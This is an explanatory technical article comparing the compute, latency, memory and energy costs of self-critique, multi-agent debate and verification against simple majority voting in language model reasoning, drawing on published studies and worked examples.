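# What self-critique, debate and verification cost in language model reasoning, and what they gain

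## What are self-critique, debate and verification, and how is their cost counted?

Self-critique, debate and verification are ways to check a language model's answer. In self-critique, the model looks for errors in its own answer and rewrites it. In debate, several copies of a model, or different models, read one another's answers and revise their own. In verification, a model or a program grades candidate answers, and the system returns the one with the highest grade. All three leave the model unchanged and use extra computation on each question, which researchers call test-time compute.

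A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next token, a sampling step picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Models usually write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Sampling is partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random, so the same question can produce different chains of thought and different answers.

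A call consists of one prompt and the finished text the model returns. The model keeps nothing between calls, so for a second call to examine the first answer, the system has to include that answer in the new prompt, and the model has to process it.

### The procedures as sequences of calls

Self-critique in its simplest form takes three calls: one to produce an answer, one to criticize it, and one to write a new answer in light of the criticism. Self-Refine repeats the last two steps, so three rounds take seven calls. Versions differ in when they stop. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a protocol in which the critique can end in a verdict of PASS, and the first answer then stands. In Reflexion, a related method, the model is asked whether its answer is correct and retries only after a "no", so the number of calls depends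 on how often it answers "no". *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) allowed Reflexion between one and ten calls.

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual form of multi-agent debate. Each agent, meaning one running copy of a model, first answers the question alone. The system then pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response. It can repeat this step for as many rounds as the budget allows, then takes a majority vote. The agents need not argue in the ordinary sense. *MADA-RL* (2026), which trains small models for this kind of exchange, makes "no claim of explicit argumentation or persuasion between agents". Adversarial debate, where two models defend opposing answers before a judge, is a separate procedure.

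Papers also count debate rounds differently. In their figures, Du and colleagues count the first, independent answers as Round 1, whereas Mirzaei counts only the revisions. Three agents that answer once and revise twice make nine calls under either convention, so calls are a safer unit than rounds.

Verification starts from several candidates. In best-of-N, the model samples N answers to the same question and a verifier picks the one to return. The verifier may be a model trained for the job, the same model prompted to pick the candidate most likely to be right, or an ordinary program. On programming tasks, Yang and colleagues ran each candidate on the example inputs that came with the problem and kept the one that passed the most. This check used no model tokens.

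### Self-consistency, the baseline without any checking

Self-consistency, or majority voting, is a much simpler way to use extra computation. The model answers the same question several times, and the most common final answer is returned. Each call runs without the output of the others, and no step checks for mistakes. Accuracy can still improve considerably. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) cites an originally reported gain of 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems.

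Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, explain the gain from majority voting with a binomial model. Suppose a question has only two possible answers and each independent sample is correct with probability p. The chance that a majority of n samples is right (n odd) is the chance of more than n/2 successes in n trials. With p = 0.6, nine samples raise the chance of a correct answer from 60% to about 73%, and more samples push it towards 100%. With p = 0.4, nine samples lower the chance from 40% to about 27%, and more samples push it towards 0%. Voting thus amplifies whatever the model already tends to say. When there are many possible wrong answers, voting can help even if p is below 0.5, because the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one.

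Voting needs answers that a program can compare for equality, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two essays are never the same, and Mirzaei notes that the voting baseline does not exist for such answers.

### What to count

The most common measure is the number of tokens the model generates across all its calls, including critiques and messages that the user never sees. This number is easy to record and does not depend on the hardware, but it leaves out the tokens the model reads, and reading is a large part of checking.

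Counting all tokens, both read and written, corrects that omission, but it weights them equally, while commercial providers charge different rates for them. The price of an answer is roughly a × (tokens read) + b × (tokens written), where a and b are the provider's rates per token. For the six models that Yang and colleagues compared, b was between 3.2 and 8 times a.

Arithmetic operations are closer to what the hardware does. A model with P parameters performs about 2P operations for each token it reads or writes, one multiplication and one addition per parameter (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026). A further term grows with context length. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives this term as 2 × layers × context length × attention width. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the main term is 14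 billion operations per token, and a context of 2,000 tokens adds about half a billion, so 2P is a good approximation at these lengths.

Time is the measure that users notice, and it depends on the order of the calls as well as their number. A system with enough hardware can generate sixteen independent samples at once, but each step of a critique has to wait for the one before it. Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* that "compute-optimal is not always system-optimal" and recommend reporting latency, the wait for a finished answer, alongside computation. Models also read tokens faster than they write them because of how the hardware works.

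### A worked example

If a question is 100 tokens long and every answer, critique and revision is 300 tokens, about the length of the chains that Mirzaei measured on GSM8K, then the model reads 100 tokens and writes 300 to produce one answer.

With an initial answer and three rounds of critique and rewriting, the model is called seven times and writes 2,100 tokens. It reads the current answer (300 tokens) for each critique, and the answer and critique (600 tokens) for each rewrite. Over three rounds, it therefore reads 2,700 tokens of earlier text, plus the question seven times.

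If three agents each answer a question and then revise twice, writing 300 tokens each time, they make nine calls and write 2,700 tokens. At each revision, every agent reads its two peers' answers, which total 600 tokens. Across the six revisions, the agents read 3,600 tokens of peer answers, plus the question once per call. This count excludes each agent's own earlier answers, which would add to the reading.

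In the verification example, the model samples eight answers, then reads all eight in a ninth call that returns only a short verdict. The last three columns show how many independent samples would use the same resources, counted in three ways. The money column uses the Claude Opus 5.5 rates that Yang and colleagues list, $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written.

| Procedure | Calls (in sequence) | Tokens written | Tokens read | Samples for the same written tokens | Samples for the same money | Samples for the same total tokens |
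|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 (1) | 300 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three rounds of self-critique | 7 (7) | 2,100 | 3,400 | 7 | about 9 | about 14 |
| Debate, three agents, two revisions | 9 (3) | 2,700 | 4,500 | 9 | about 11 | 18 |
| Eight samples and a verdict | 9 (2) | about 2,400 | 3,300 | 8 | about 10 | about 14 |

Comparing this debate with nine samples is therefore fair if only written tokens count, but it favors debate if tokens read count equally, because debate then uses twice as many. The figure in brackets affects the waiting time, since it counts tokens that must be written one after another. Self-critique writes 2,100 tokens in sequence and debate 900, while independent samples take only as long as the longest one if the hardware can run them all in parallel.

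Actual token counts differ from these round numbers. Critiques are often shorter than answers, and in Mirzaei's tests on GSM8K, three rounds of Self-Refine produced between 1,374 and 1,784 tokens, the equivalent of five or six samples. Models in a debate can read far more tokens than the example assumes. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared nine-call debates with nine samples on 23 small open models. Averaged over five tasks, the debates produced 1.06 times as many tokens as the samples, processed 3.42 times as many in total and took 1.61 times as long.

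### When the ranking changes with the measure

On GSM8K alone, debate in the experiments of Ferreira and colleagues generated 0.84 times as many tokens as the nine samples but processed 3.36 times as many in total. Which method appears to use more tokens therefore depends on whether one counts only generated tokens or all of them.

The same reversal appears in *Thinking Before You Speak* (2025), which compares its own prompting method with voting over five samples on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Both scored 61%. The new method wrote about 1,000 tokens per question, compared with 2,217 for voting, and took about half the time. But it read 18,164 tokens, compared with 13,335, so its total was higher. The paper argues that prompt tokens are cheap and that a system can cache them, storing the work of reading them for reuse. This is a reasonable defence where the provider charges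 less for those tokens.

A low price per token can also mislead. GLM-5, an open model in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, costs $1.00 per million tokens read and $3.20 per million written, less than Claude Opus 5.5. Yet it cost more per competition mathematics problem (17.5 cents against 10.3) and solved fewer of them (65% against 95%). The best choice can also depend on when a model is used, because some prices vary by time of day. At DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's peak rate, three samples and a vote cost 14.4 cents a problem and solved 50 of 60, so a single answer from Opus 5.5, which solved 57, was both cheaper and more accurate. At the off-peak rate, about half the peak rate, the same tokens cost 7.2 cents a problem, which made the vote a sensible choice for someone willing to give up some accuracy.

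### Why the budgets have to match

Papers proposing a way to check answers have often compared it with one chain of thought. That comparison cannot show that checking helped, because the method also used several times the computation, which raises accuracy even without checking. Mirzaei measured this effect on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. One sampled chain of 297 tokens was right 70.1% of the time, and a vote over sixteen chains, which used 4,749 tokens, was right 80.9% of the time. To show that checking helps, a method that uses 1,800 tokens on that model has to beat about 78%, the accuracy that voting reaches with the same number of tokens.

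In the original debate experiments, Du and colleagues tested ChatGPT on grade-school mathematics and reported 77% for a single answer, 81% for a majority vote among agents and 85% for debate, each with an uncertainty of about four points. The vote gave half of debate's gain over a single answer without any agent reading another's work, and it used fewer calls. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that debate among copies of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model (one trained to write long chains of thought) scored 90% on one task, compared with 85% for a single agent. Debate used 21,472 tokens and the single agent used 1,473, so the tokens spent on debate would have been enough for fourteen separate answers.

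The remedy is to give the baseline the same budget, by a stated measure, before comparing results. Wang and colleagues focused on such comparisons in their 2024 study. They tested seven strategies, including debate, Reflexion and several ways of planning a solution, on five models from Mistral-7B to GPT-4, using five datasets that covered mathematics, common sense and questions that require several facts at once. For each strategy they plotted accuracy against the number of calls and against total tokens read and written, and they proposed money as a third measure. An earlier version of the paper reports limits of 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question, which allowed 20 samples for self-consistency, 18 calls for a debate of six agents over three rounds, and 19 calls for Reflexion.

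At equal budgets, self-consistency generally matched or beat the more elaborate methods. In debate, six agents first answer independently, so for the first six calls its accuracy matched that of self-consistency. From the seventh call, the agents read one another's answers, and accuracy rose more slowly than it did with more independent samples. The one clear exception was Tree of Thoughts, which searches through partial solutions and has the model evaluate each one. With GPT-4, it beat self-consistency by a wide margin on an arithmetic puzzle, even after every token was counted, but it lost when run with GPT-3.5.

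The study's argument is better supported than its numbers. It used only 100 questions from each dataset and reports no confidence intervals or significance tests. Extrapolating from later data, Mirzaei estimates that a 95% interval on the difference between two methods would extend 3 to 8 points either way at that sample size, which is wider than many of the gaps in dispute. A shared cap also matches the methods' actual usage only loosely, because they stop at different points below it.

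Researchers were slower to count the checking itself toward the budget. Yang and colleagues list eleven earlier controlled comparisons of test-time methods. Seven used a judge to select among answers, but only two, including the study by Wang and colleagues, counted the judge's calls against the budget. Mirzaei matched budgets more closely in another way. He sampled sixteen chains per question, computed the accuracy of voting at eight sizes from one chain to sixteen, and interpolated linearly between those points. He then compared each method with the estimated accuracy of voting at the same number of generated tokens.

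## Why does checking slow down a model's output?

The waits between the steps of a critique add up because a language model writes far more slowly than it reads. This is due to how graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, handle reading and writing.

### Reading and writing

Engineers call the reading phase prefill and the writing phase decoding. During prefill, the whole prompt is available at once, so the GPU can process its tokens in parallel. It fetches each block of the model's weights (the learned parameters) from memory and applies it to hundreds or thousands of tokens, so prefill is limited by how fast the GPU can do arithmetic. During decoding, each new token depends on the one before, so the GPU has to fetch all the weights again for every token. It does very little arithmetic with each weight and spends most of its time waiting for weights to arrive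 from memory.

For example, a model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits (2 bytes) each has 16 GB of weights. NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre GPU, can move 3.35 TB per second from its memory, so loading the weights takes at least 4.8 ms for each decoding step. The arithmetic for one token is about 16 billion operations, which takes the chip less than 0.02 ms at its peak rate. At best, then, the model can read a 300-token answer in about the time it needs to write one more token.

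Measurements come fairly close to this bound. In *EdgeReasoning*, Kubwimana and Huang (2025) ran reasoning models on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small GPU system for robots and vehicles whose memory transfers 204.8 GB per second. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the lower bound is 78 ms per token, and they measured about 100 ms. On a set of multiple-choice questions, their three models wrote 2.4 to 7.3 times as many tokens as they read, but spent 192 to 569 times as long writing as reading.

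The model keeps a set of numbers, the keys and values, in GPU memory for every token it has read or written. The attention mechanism uses this key-value cache to process later tokens, so the model does not have to reprocess all the earlier text at each step. *Where Should Agents Live?* (Fortuna, Hanžel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cache takes up 131 kB per token in Llama-3.1-8B and 56 kB in Qwen2.5-7B. A 300-token answer from the Llama model therefore needs about 39 MB. This is far less memory than the weights take up, but the cache grows with every token of every chain.

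### Samples run side by side, critiques wait in line

Fetching the weights takes up most of a decoding step, so the GPU can save time by batching, which means using the same fetched weights to extend several texts at once. A batch of eight 300-token samples takes 300 steps, the same as a single sample. A critique loop that writes 1,800 tokens in a row takes 1,800 steps. The table applies the 4.8 ms minimum to these cases and to a debate in which three agents answer and then revise twice. It ignores reading time, the cache and software overheads.

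| Procedure | Tokens written | Steps in sequence | Shortest possible wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 300 | 300 | 1.4 s |
| Eight independent samples | 2,400 | 300 | 1.4 s |
| Debate, three agents, two revisions | 2,700 | 900 | 4.3 s |
| Critique loop | 1,800 | 1,800 | 8.6 s |

The critique loop writes fewer tokens than the eight samples but takes six times as long. Mirzaei therefore notes that Self-Refine and Reflexion look better when measured by generated tokens than by time. Debate falls between the two in time, and each of its rounds has to wait for the slowest agent. If the longest message in each round had 400 tokens instead of 300, the debate would take 5.7 s.

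Batching does add some time in practice. On the Jetson, Kubwimana and Huang found that generating 64 samples in parallel, with answers of at most 128 tokens, took about twice as long as generating one, while producing 64 times the text.

Adding GPUs speeds up a single chain much less than it speeds up a set of independent samples. The usual method, tensor parallelism, splits every layer's weights across several GPUs so that each has less to fetch. The GPUs then have to exchange partial results at every layer. Zhao and colleagues tested this with up to four GH200 GPUs on competition mathematics problems. Four GPUs made a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model only about 1.7 times as fast on average, so each answer used about 2.4 times as much GPU time as on one GPU. Models with 1.5 billion parameters ran slower on several GPUs than on one. With four independent samples, each GPU could generate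 its own sample instead.

Speculative decoding worked better in the same study. A fast predictor guesses the next few tokens, and the model checks all the guesses in one pass, which is faster than generating the tokens one at a time. Even a simple predictor that looked for repeated phrases and proposed five tokens at a time consistently reduced the wait, though its effect on cost per token was harder to predict for the 14-billion-parameter models. This technique would speed up critiques as well as answers, but the critique would still have to come after the answer.

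### One user's wait and everyone's output

A provider has to consider throughput as well as latency. Throughput is how much the system produces for all its users. Larger batches usually improve throughput and worsen latency. On the Jetson, a 1.5-billion-parameter model took 4,358 seconds to work through a set of competition problems one at a time, writing 44 tokens per second. In batches of 30, each chain slowed to about 21 tokens per second, but the whole set took 398 seconds. The estimated cost of electricity and hardware fell from 30 cents to under 3 cents per million tokens.

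Energy follows the same pattern on larger machines. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the power drawn by a whole server with two Blackwell GPUs running Qwen3.8-27B. The server used about 30 joules per written token when it handled mathematics problems one at a time, and 0.92 joules when it received 16 chat requests per second and could batch them. Letting the model think before answering hardly changed the energy per token, but the model wrote 75% more tokens on the harder of two mathematics sets, so the energy per problem rose by about the same proportion.

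A provider with many users can therefore fill its batches without anyone asking for extra samples. On such a server, eight samples for one user take eight places that other requests could have used. That user waits less than with a critique loop, but the effect on other users depends on the total work, and eight samples use a third more tokens than the 1,800-token loop. Sampling saves the most time over the loop on an idle machine, where the extra places would otherwise go unused.

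### Long chains make each token slower

All chains in a batch share the same weights, but each has its own cache, and the GPU has to read every cache at each step. With Llama-3.1-8B, the caches for 64 chains of 2,000 tokens take up about 17 GB, slightly more than the weights. This roughly doubles the minimum time per step on the H100, from 4.8 to about 9.8 ms.

The total computation also grows faster than the length of the chain. To write the thousandth token, the model looks up the 999 before it, so a chain of L tokens takes about L²/2 lookups, and doubling its length quadruples them. A critique loop that keeps all 1,800 tokens of its history in view needs about six times as many lookups as six separate 300-token samples, although both write the same number of tokens.

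*Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by converting memory traffic into an equivalent amount of arithmetic. By this measure, it estimates that attention takes 10 to 1,000 times as much computation as the weights do for chains of more than 4,096 tokens in large batches. Small models therefore save less than their size suggests, because the cache shrinks much less than the weights do. Qwen3-0.6B has 1.2 GB of weights but needs 3.5 GB of cache for a chain of 32,000 tokens, while Qwen3-32B, more than fifty times the size, needs only 8 GB of cache. If we count only the work done with the weights, 8,000 tokens from a 14-billion-parameter model take as much computation as 24,000 from a 4-billion-parameter one. If we instead base the estimate on cache traffic, they take as much as only 9,000 from the smaller model.

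On competition mathematics with the Qwen3 models, Sadhukhan and colleagues found that additional computing resources were best used for a larger model, up to about 14 billion parameters, and only then for longer chains or more samples. For another model family, the threshold was 7 billion. They calculated resource use from the specifications of NVIDIA's B200 rather than timing it, and their tests with multiple samples assumed a checker that always recognized a correct answer. To reduce resource use, the paper proposes sparse attention, in which the model processes each new token using only the most relevant parts of the cache.

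This result applies to busy servers. The paper acknowledges that when a model runs for one person at home or on a robot, most of the time goes to reading the weights from memory. Kubwimana and Huang found that the time per token rose by only 3.1% as the prompt grew from one token to about 4,000.

The effect is also large on current models at the context lengths that long agent sessions can reach. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of generating output on rented H100s with prompts of varied length in *You don't need long context*. Raising the context limit from 16,000 tokens to 256,000 made each output token 3.6 times as expensive for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times for Qwen 3 Coder Next. Customers may not notice, because providers often charge the same price per token at any length. But a review at the end of a long coding session costs whoever runs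 the hardware more per token than the same review in a fresh, short context.

### What happens when the memory fills

The cache also takes up GPU memory. An H100 with 80 GB of memory has about 64 GB left after loading the 8-billion-parameter model, enough for roughly 490,000 tokens of cache. This fits more than a thousand chains of 400 tokens, but only 21 chains of 22,700 tokens, a typical length for a small reasoning model on a hard competition problem. A user who samples eight of these longer chains fills more than a third of the available memory by the time the chains finish.

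When the space for caches runs out, the serving software pauses some chains and discards their caches or moves them elsewhere. A paused chain can resume once another finishes, but the system must first restore its cache. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay this causes in self-consistency with 64 samples on a single GH200 with 96 GB of memory. With an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on problems from a mathematics tournament, waiting for space took 1,526 seconds, more than the 1,256 seconds spent writing.

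The STEP method avoids the queue by deleting chains. A small scoring network uses the model's internal state at the end of each reasoning step to estimate whether the chain will reach a correct answer. When the memory is full, the system deletes the chain with the lowest average score and frees its cache. It then picks the final answer by a vote among the remaining chains, weighted by their scores. On the same tournament problems, STEP spent 1,024 seconds writing and no time waiting. Most of the saving therefore came from removing the queue rather than from writing less. Slim-SC, which instead removes chains that resemble one another, spent slightly less time writing (983 seconds) but still waited 1,155 seconds.

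Liang and colleagues tested STEP on six benchmarks with three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. They report that it cut latency by 45 to 70% on average compared with self-consistency, and that accuracy was 0.4 to 7.5 points higher. The time savings varied greatly with chain length. The results below are for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

| Benchmark | Tokens in a single chain | One chain | 64 chains and a vote | STEP, starting from 64 |
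|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 22,700 | 145 s | 1,430 s | 675 s |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 8,900 | 54 s | 252 s | 223 s |
| DivLogicEval (logic) | 8,700 | 49 s | 228 s | 209 s |

Memory explains much of this pattern. At Llama-3.1-8B's 131 kB per token, 64 chains of 22,700 tokens would need about 190 GB, twice the GPU's memory. At 8,900 tokens they would need 75 GB and might just fit, so there would be little waiting time to remove. The table also shows that running samples in parallel has limits. With long chains, 64 samples took ten times as long as one, whereas the short answers on the Jetson took only twice as long.

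STEP needs a scorer trained for each model. Like any voting method, it also needs answers that a program can compare. It has to run inside the serving software, so customers using a model through a commercial API cannot add it. The saving may differ on systems with several GPUs or other ways of managing memory.

### Reusing text that the model has already read

Prompt caching, also called prefix caching, saves the keys and values from an earlier call so that the system doesn't have to process the same text again. *SparseX* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a token's keys and values depend on everything before it, so the system can reuse them exactly only if the new prompt begins with the same tokens as the old one.

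Self-critique can meet this condition if it continues a single conversation, because each prompt then repeats the previous text and adds an instruction at the end. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Butler, Kozodoi and colleagues (2025) tested caching on Amazon's Bedrock service with a task that turned questions into database queries, starting from a prompt of about 1,000 tokens. Over three rounds of self-reflection, caching reduced the cost by up to 28% but barely changed the wait. They suggest that fetching the saved state took about as long as computing it again. There was probably little time to save anyway, because the model spends most of the wait generating output.

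Independent samples also benefit from caching, since the system can process their shared question once. Debate benefits less because an agent's answer follows different text when the system pastes it into another agent's prompt, so the system has to process it again even with ordinary caching. SparseX can reuse such passages from the middle of a prompt by recomputing only the tokens that matter most in the new context. It was built partly for debate-like exchanges between agents, but the reused state only approximates what processing the full prompt would produce.

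### Reading is cheap only on a quiet machine

Reading a peer's answer adds almost no time for one user, but it can account for much of the energy a debate uses when many chains are batched. Batching spreads the work of fetching the weights over many written tokens. Reading benefits far less because the model already processes those tokens in parallel. Fortuna and colleagues measured this for Qwen2.5-7B on an A100, an older data-centre GPU. Their fitted rates are about 0.023 joules per token read, whatever the batch size, and 3.2/B + 0.02 joules per token written, where B is the number of chains in the batch. Writing a token therefore takes about 70 times as much energy as reading one with two chains, but only about 1.4 times as much with 256.

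The nine-call debate in the worked example writes 2,700 tokens and reads 4,500, while nine independent samples write the same number and read 900. At these rates and without prompt caching, the debate uses about 2% more energy than the samples in a batch of two, but about 75% more in a batch of 256. Counting only written tokens therefore gives a reasonable estimate of energy use for a model running alone, but counting all tokens gives a closer estimate on a busy server.

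The amount of text agents have to read also grows quickly with the number of agents. If every agent reads every other agent's messages, doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of messages they exchange. In the same experiments, raising the batch size from 16 to 256 cut energy use by 38% with two agents but only 15% with thirty.

Fortuna and colleagues also compared teams of agents on 24 faults in Kubernetes, software that manages services across many machines. A single agent based on Qwen3.5-9B repaired 61.7% of the faults and used 17.4 kilojoules per successful repair. Five team designs, including a worker with a critic and a worker with a verifier, used between 29.0 and 79.2 kilojoules per successful repair. Only one team, with a planner, a reviewer, a worker and a verifier, repaired more faults than the single agent. It repaired 64.6%, less than one extra repair per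 pass through the 24 faults, and used 2.9 times as much energy per run. The energy figures are estimates from token counts and the fitted rates, not meter readings, and they leave out prompt caching, which would reduce energy use for the teams that reread the most.

In agent work, time often goes to tools as well as to the model. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured ten applications in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*. In five of them, tools and their environments accounted for most of the wait, or about as much as the model. A coding agent that checks its work by running tests may wait longer for the tests than for its own critique. In production, sessions often sat idle for minutes or hours between steps. Keeping the cache during such a pause ties up memory that other requests could use, but if the system deletes it, the model has to read the whole conversation again.

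## Does rewriting an answer after self-critique repay its cost?

When small models answer questions with a single correct answer, rewriting after self-critique is usually not worth the extra tokens. Accuracy improves more if the model uses the same tokens to generate fresh answers and picks the most common one. Rewriting is easier to justify in open-ended writing, where there are no matching answers to count, and in programming, where failed tests can show which answers need another attempt.

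### Self-Refine and Reflexion

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) prompts a model to critique and rewrite its answer, using examples of feedback that names a specific fault and suggests a specific change. For a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, useful feedback would suggest the formula n(n+1)/2. The prompt for each rewrite includes all earlier versions and feedback so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes. The process runs at most four times and ends earlier if the feedback contains a stop signal.

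Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, Self-Refine scored about 20 points higher on average than a single answer. The largest gains came on tasks with many acceptable answers. In dialogue, the preference score for GPT-4's responses rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. On grade-school math, the gain was between 0 and 0.2 points, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the answers was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain on math exceeded 5 points.

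Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 cases in which the method had failed on mathematics or code. In 94% of them, the feedback misidentified where the error was or suggested an unsuitable fix. In the other 6%, the feedback was good but the model applied it incorrectly.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) separates grading from criticism. The model attempts a task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. After a failure, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The system adds the last one to three reflections to the prompt for the next attempt. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts the result.

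How much rewriting helps depends heavily on the evaluator that checks each attempt. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared each attempt with the known correct answer. On programming tasks, the model wrote and ran up to six of its own tests. With GPT-4, rewriting based on these tests raised accuracy from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but lowered it from 80% to 77% on MBPP, a similar set. Much of the difference arose because the tests were less reliable on MBPP, where 16.3% of the programs that passed them were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

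Shinn and colleagues then tested the method with parts removed on 50 hard Rust programming problems. A single attempt solved 60%, and the full method solved 68%. Reflection without tests solved 52%, because the model kept editing programs that were already correct. Both results differ from the single attempt by only four problems, but larger experiments found the same weakness.

### Correction without the right answer

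*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined how much of the reported benefit came from access to the correct answers. In the first test, the model critiqued and rewrote its answer up to twice, and a program stopped the loop as soon as the answer was right. In the second, there was no such program, and the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

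| Model and benchmark | First answer | Stopping when right | No outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Even the gains in the middle column may not reflect good criticism. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a program that guessed twice at random among the other four whenever GPT-3.5 was wrong would reach about 88% accuracy.

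The size of the loss depended on the model and the wording of the prompt. Across three critique prompts, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to between 90% and 91% after two rounds, while Llama-2-70B's fell from 62% to between 30.5% and 41.5%. Every model except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per benchmark, so a drop of a point or less means little. The losses for Llama-2 are far too large to be noise.

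Huang and colleagues found another problem in one of the original Self-Refine tasks, which was to write text containing 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly require all of them, but the feedback prompt had the model identify any that were missing. Self-Refine had raised coverage from 44% to 67% with six extra calls. When the researchers put the full requirement in the first prompt, a single answer covered 81.8% of the concepts, and self-critique then lowered this to 75.1%.

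### When corrections outweigh new mistakes

Whether a rewrite helps depends on three numbers. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, f the fix rate (the share of wrong answers that the rewrite corrects) and b the break rate (the share of right answers that it spoils). The rewrite corrects (1 − a)f of all questions and spoils ab, so accuracy changes by

(1 − a)f − ab.

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, then fixes 20% of its wrong answers and breaks 5% of its right ones when it revises. Out of 1,000 questions, it starts with 800 right and 200 wrong. It fixes 40 and breaks 40, so its accuracy doesn't change, even though it fixes wrong answers at four times the rate it breaks right ones.

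Rewriting improves accuracy only if f/b is greater than a/(1 − a). At 50% accuracy, the fix rate f only has to exceed the break rate b. At 95%, f has to be more than nineteen times b. A stronger model needs a much more reliable critic because it has more right answers to lose. In the results above, GPT-4 lost 6.5 points on GSM8K, so it must have changed at least 6.8% of its right answers to wrong ones. In the test where a program stopped the loop at every right answer, b was zero, so accuracy could not fall.

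Rewriting uses extra tokens even when it corrects only as many answers as it makes wrong, which leaves accuracy unchanged. Suppose the first answers have accuracy a, and rewriting corrects a fraction f of the wrong ones and makes a fraction b of the right ones wrong. If voting with the same token budget has accuracy V, rewriting is worth the tokens only when its gain in accuracy, (1 − a)f − ab, is greater than the gain from voting, V − a.

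### Rewriting and voting at the same token cost

Mirzaei measured that gap for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. He tested seven methods on the two smaller models and four on the largest, comparing each with voting at the same number of generated tokens. No method was significantly better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten, the method was significantly worse, and all ten involved a model judging or rewriting its own work.

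The table shows the two rewriting methods. Forced Reflexion is Mirzaei's variant, which reflects and retries three times regardless of the model's assessment of its answer. Each voting column shows voting with the same number of tokens as the method to its left.

| Model and benchmark | One chain | Self-Refine | Vote, same tokens | Forced Reflexion | Vote, same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% | 71.3% | 76.3% |
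| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% | 43.3% | 52.3% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% | 60.7% | 64.9% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 92.9% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% | 63.3% | 73.5% |

In five of the six settings, Self-Refine had exactly the same accuracy as a single chain but used about five or six times as many tokens. Either the rewrites changed very few answers, or they corrected as many as they spoiled. With the 7B model, Self-Refine was 3.6 points below voting on GSM8K and 6.3 points below on MATH-500, and forced Reflexion was 5.5 and 10.1 points below. To match voting on GSM8K, Self-Refine would have had to correct about a third of the 7B model's wrong answers without spoiling any right ones.

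Mirzaei built the forced variant because the published version of Reflexion had no effect on the smallest model. When prompted to judge whether its answer was correct, the 1.5B model answered yes on all 300 questions, so it never retried. Its Reflexion score on GSM8K, 74.0% using 323 tokens, was therefore the score of a single chain. A paper that reports only accuracy can thus attribute a result to reflection when no reflection took place. The plain chain in the table should have given the same answers but scored two points lower, so gaps of that size between single runs mean little. The 3B model did retry, on 23% of the GSM8K questions and 69% of the MATH-500 questions.

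Mirzaei counts ten significant results after correcting for multiple comparisons within each pairing of model and benchmark. Correcting across all 36 comparisons leaves only two significant results, both on MATH-500. These are forced Reflexion with the 7B model and best-of-N with the 3B model. The consistency of the results is more persuasive. Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and best-of-N scored below voting in all 18 of their comparisons, although these comparisons share questions and so are not independent.

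### Choosing an answer and counting answers

The best-of-N results are a cleaner test of whether the models could recognize a correct answer. Mirzaei compared each model's choice among eight solutions with the most common answer among those eight.

| Model and benchmark | Model's choice | Most common answer | Questions where they differed | Model right, when only one was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | 30 of 150 | 12.5% |
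| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | 55 of 150 | 9.5% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | 17 of 150 | 21.4% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | 48 of 150 | 3.6% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | 8 of 150 | 20.0% |
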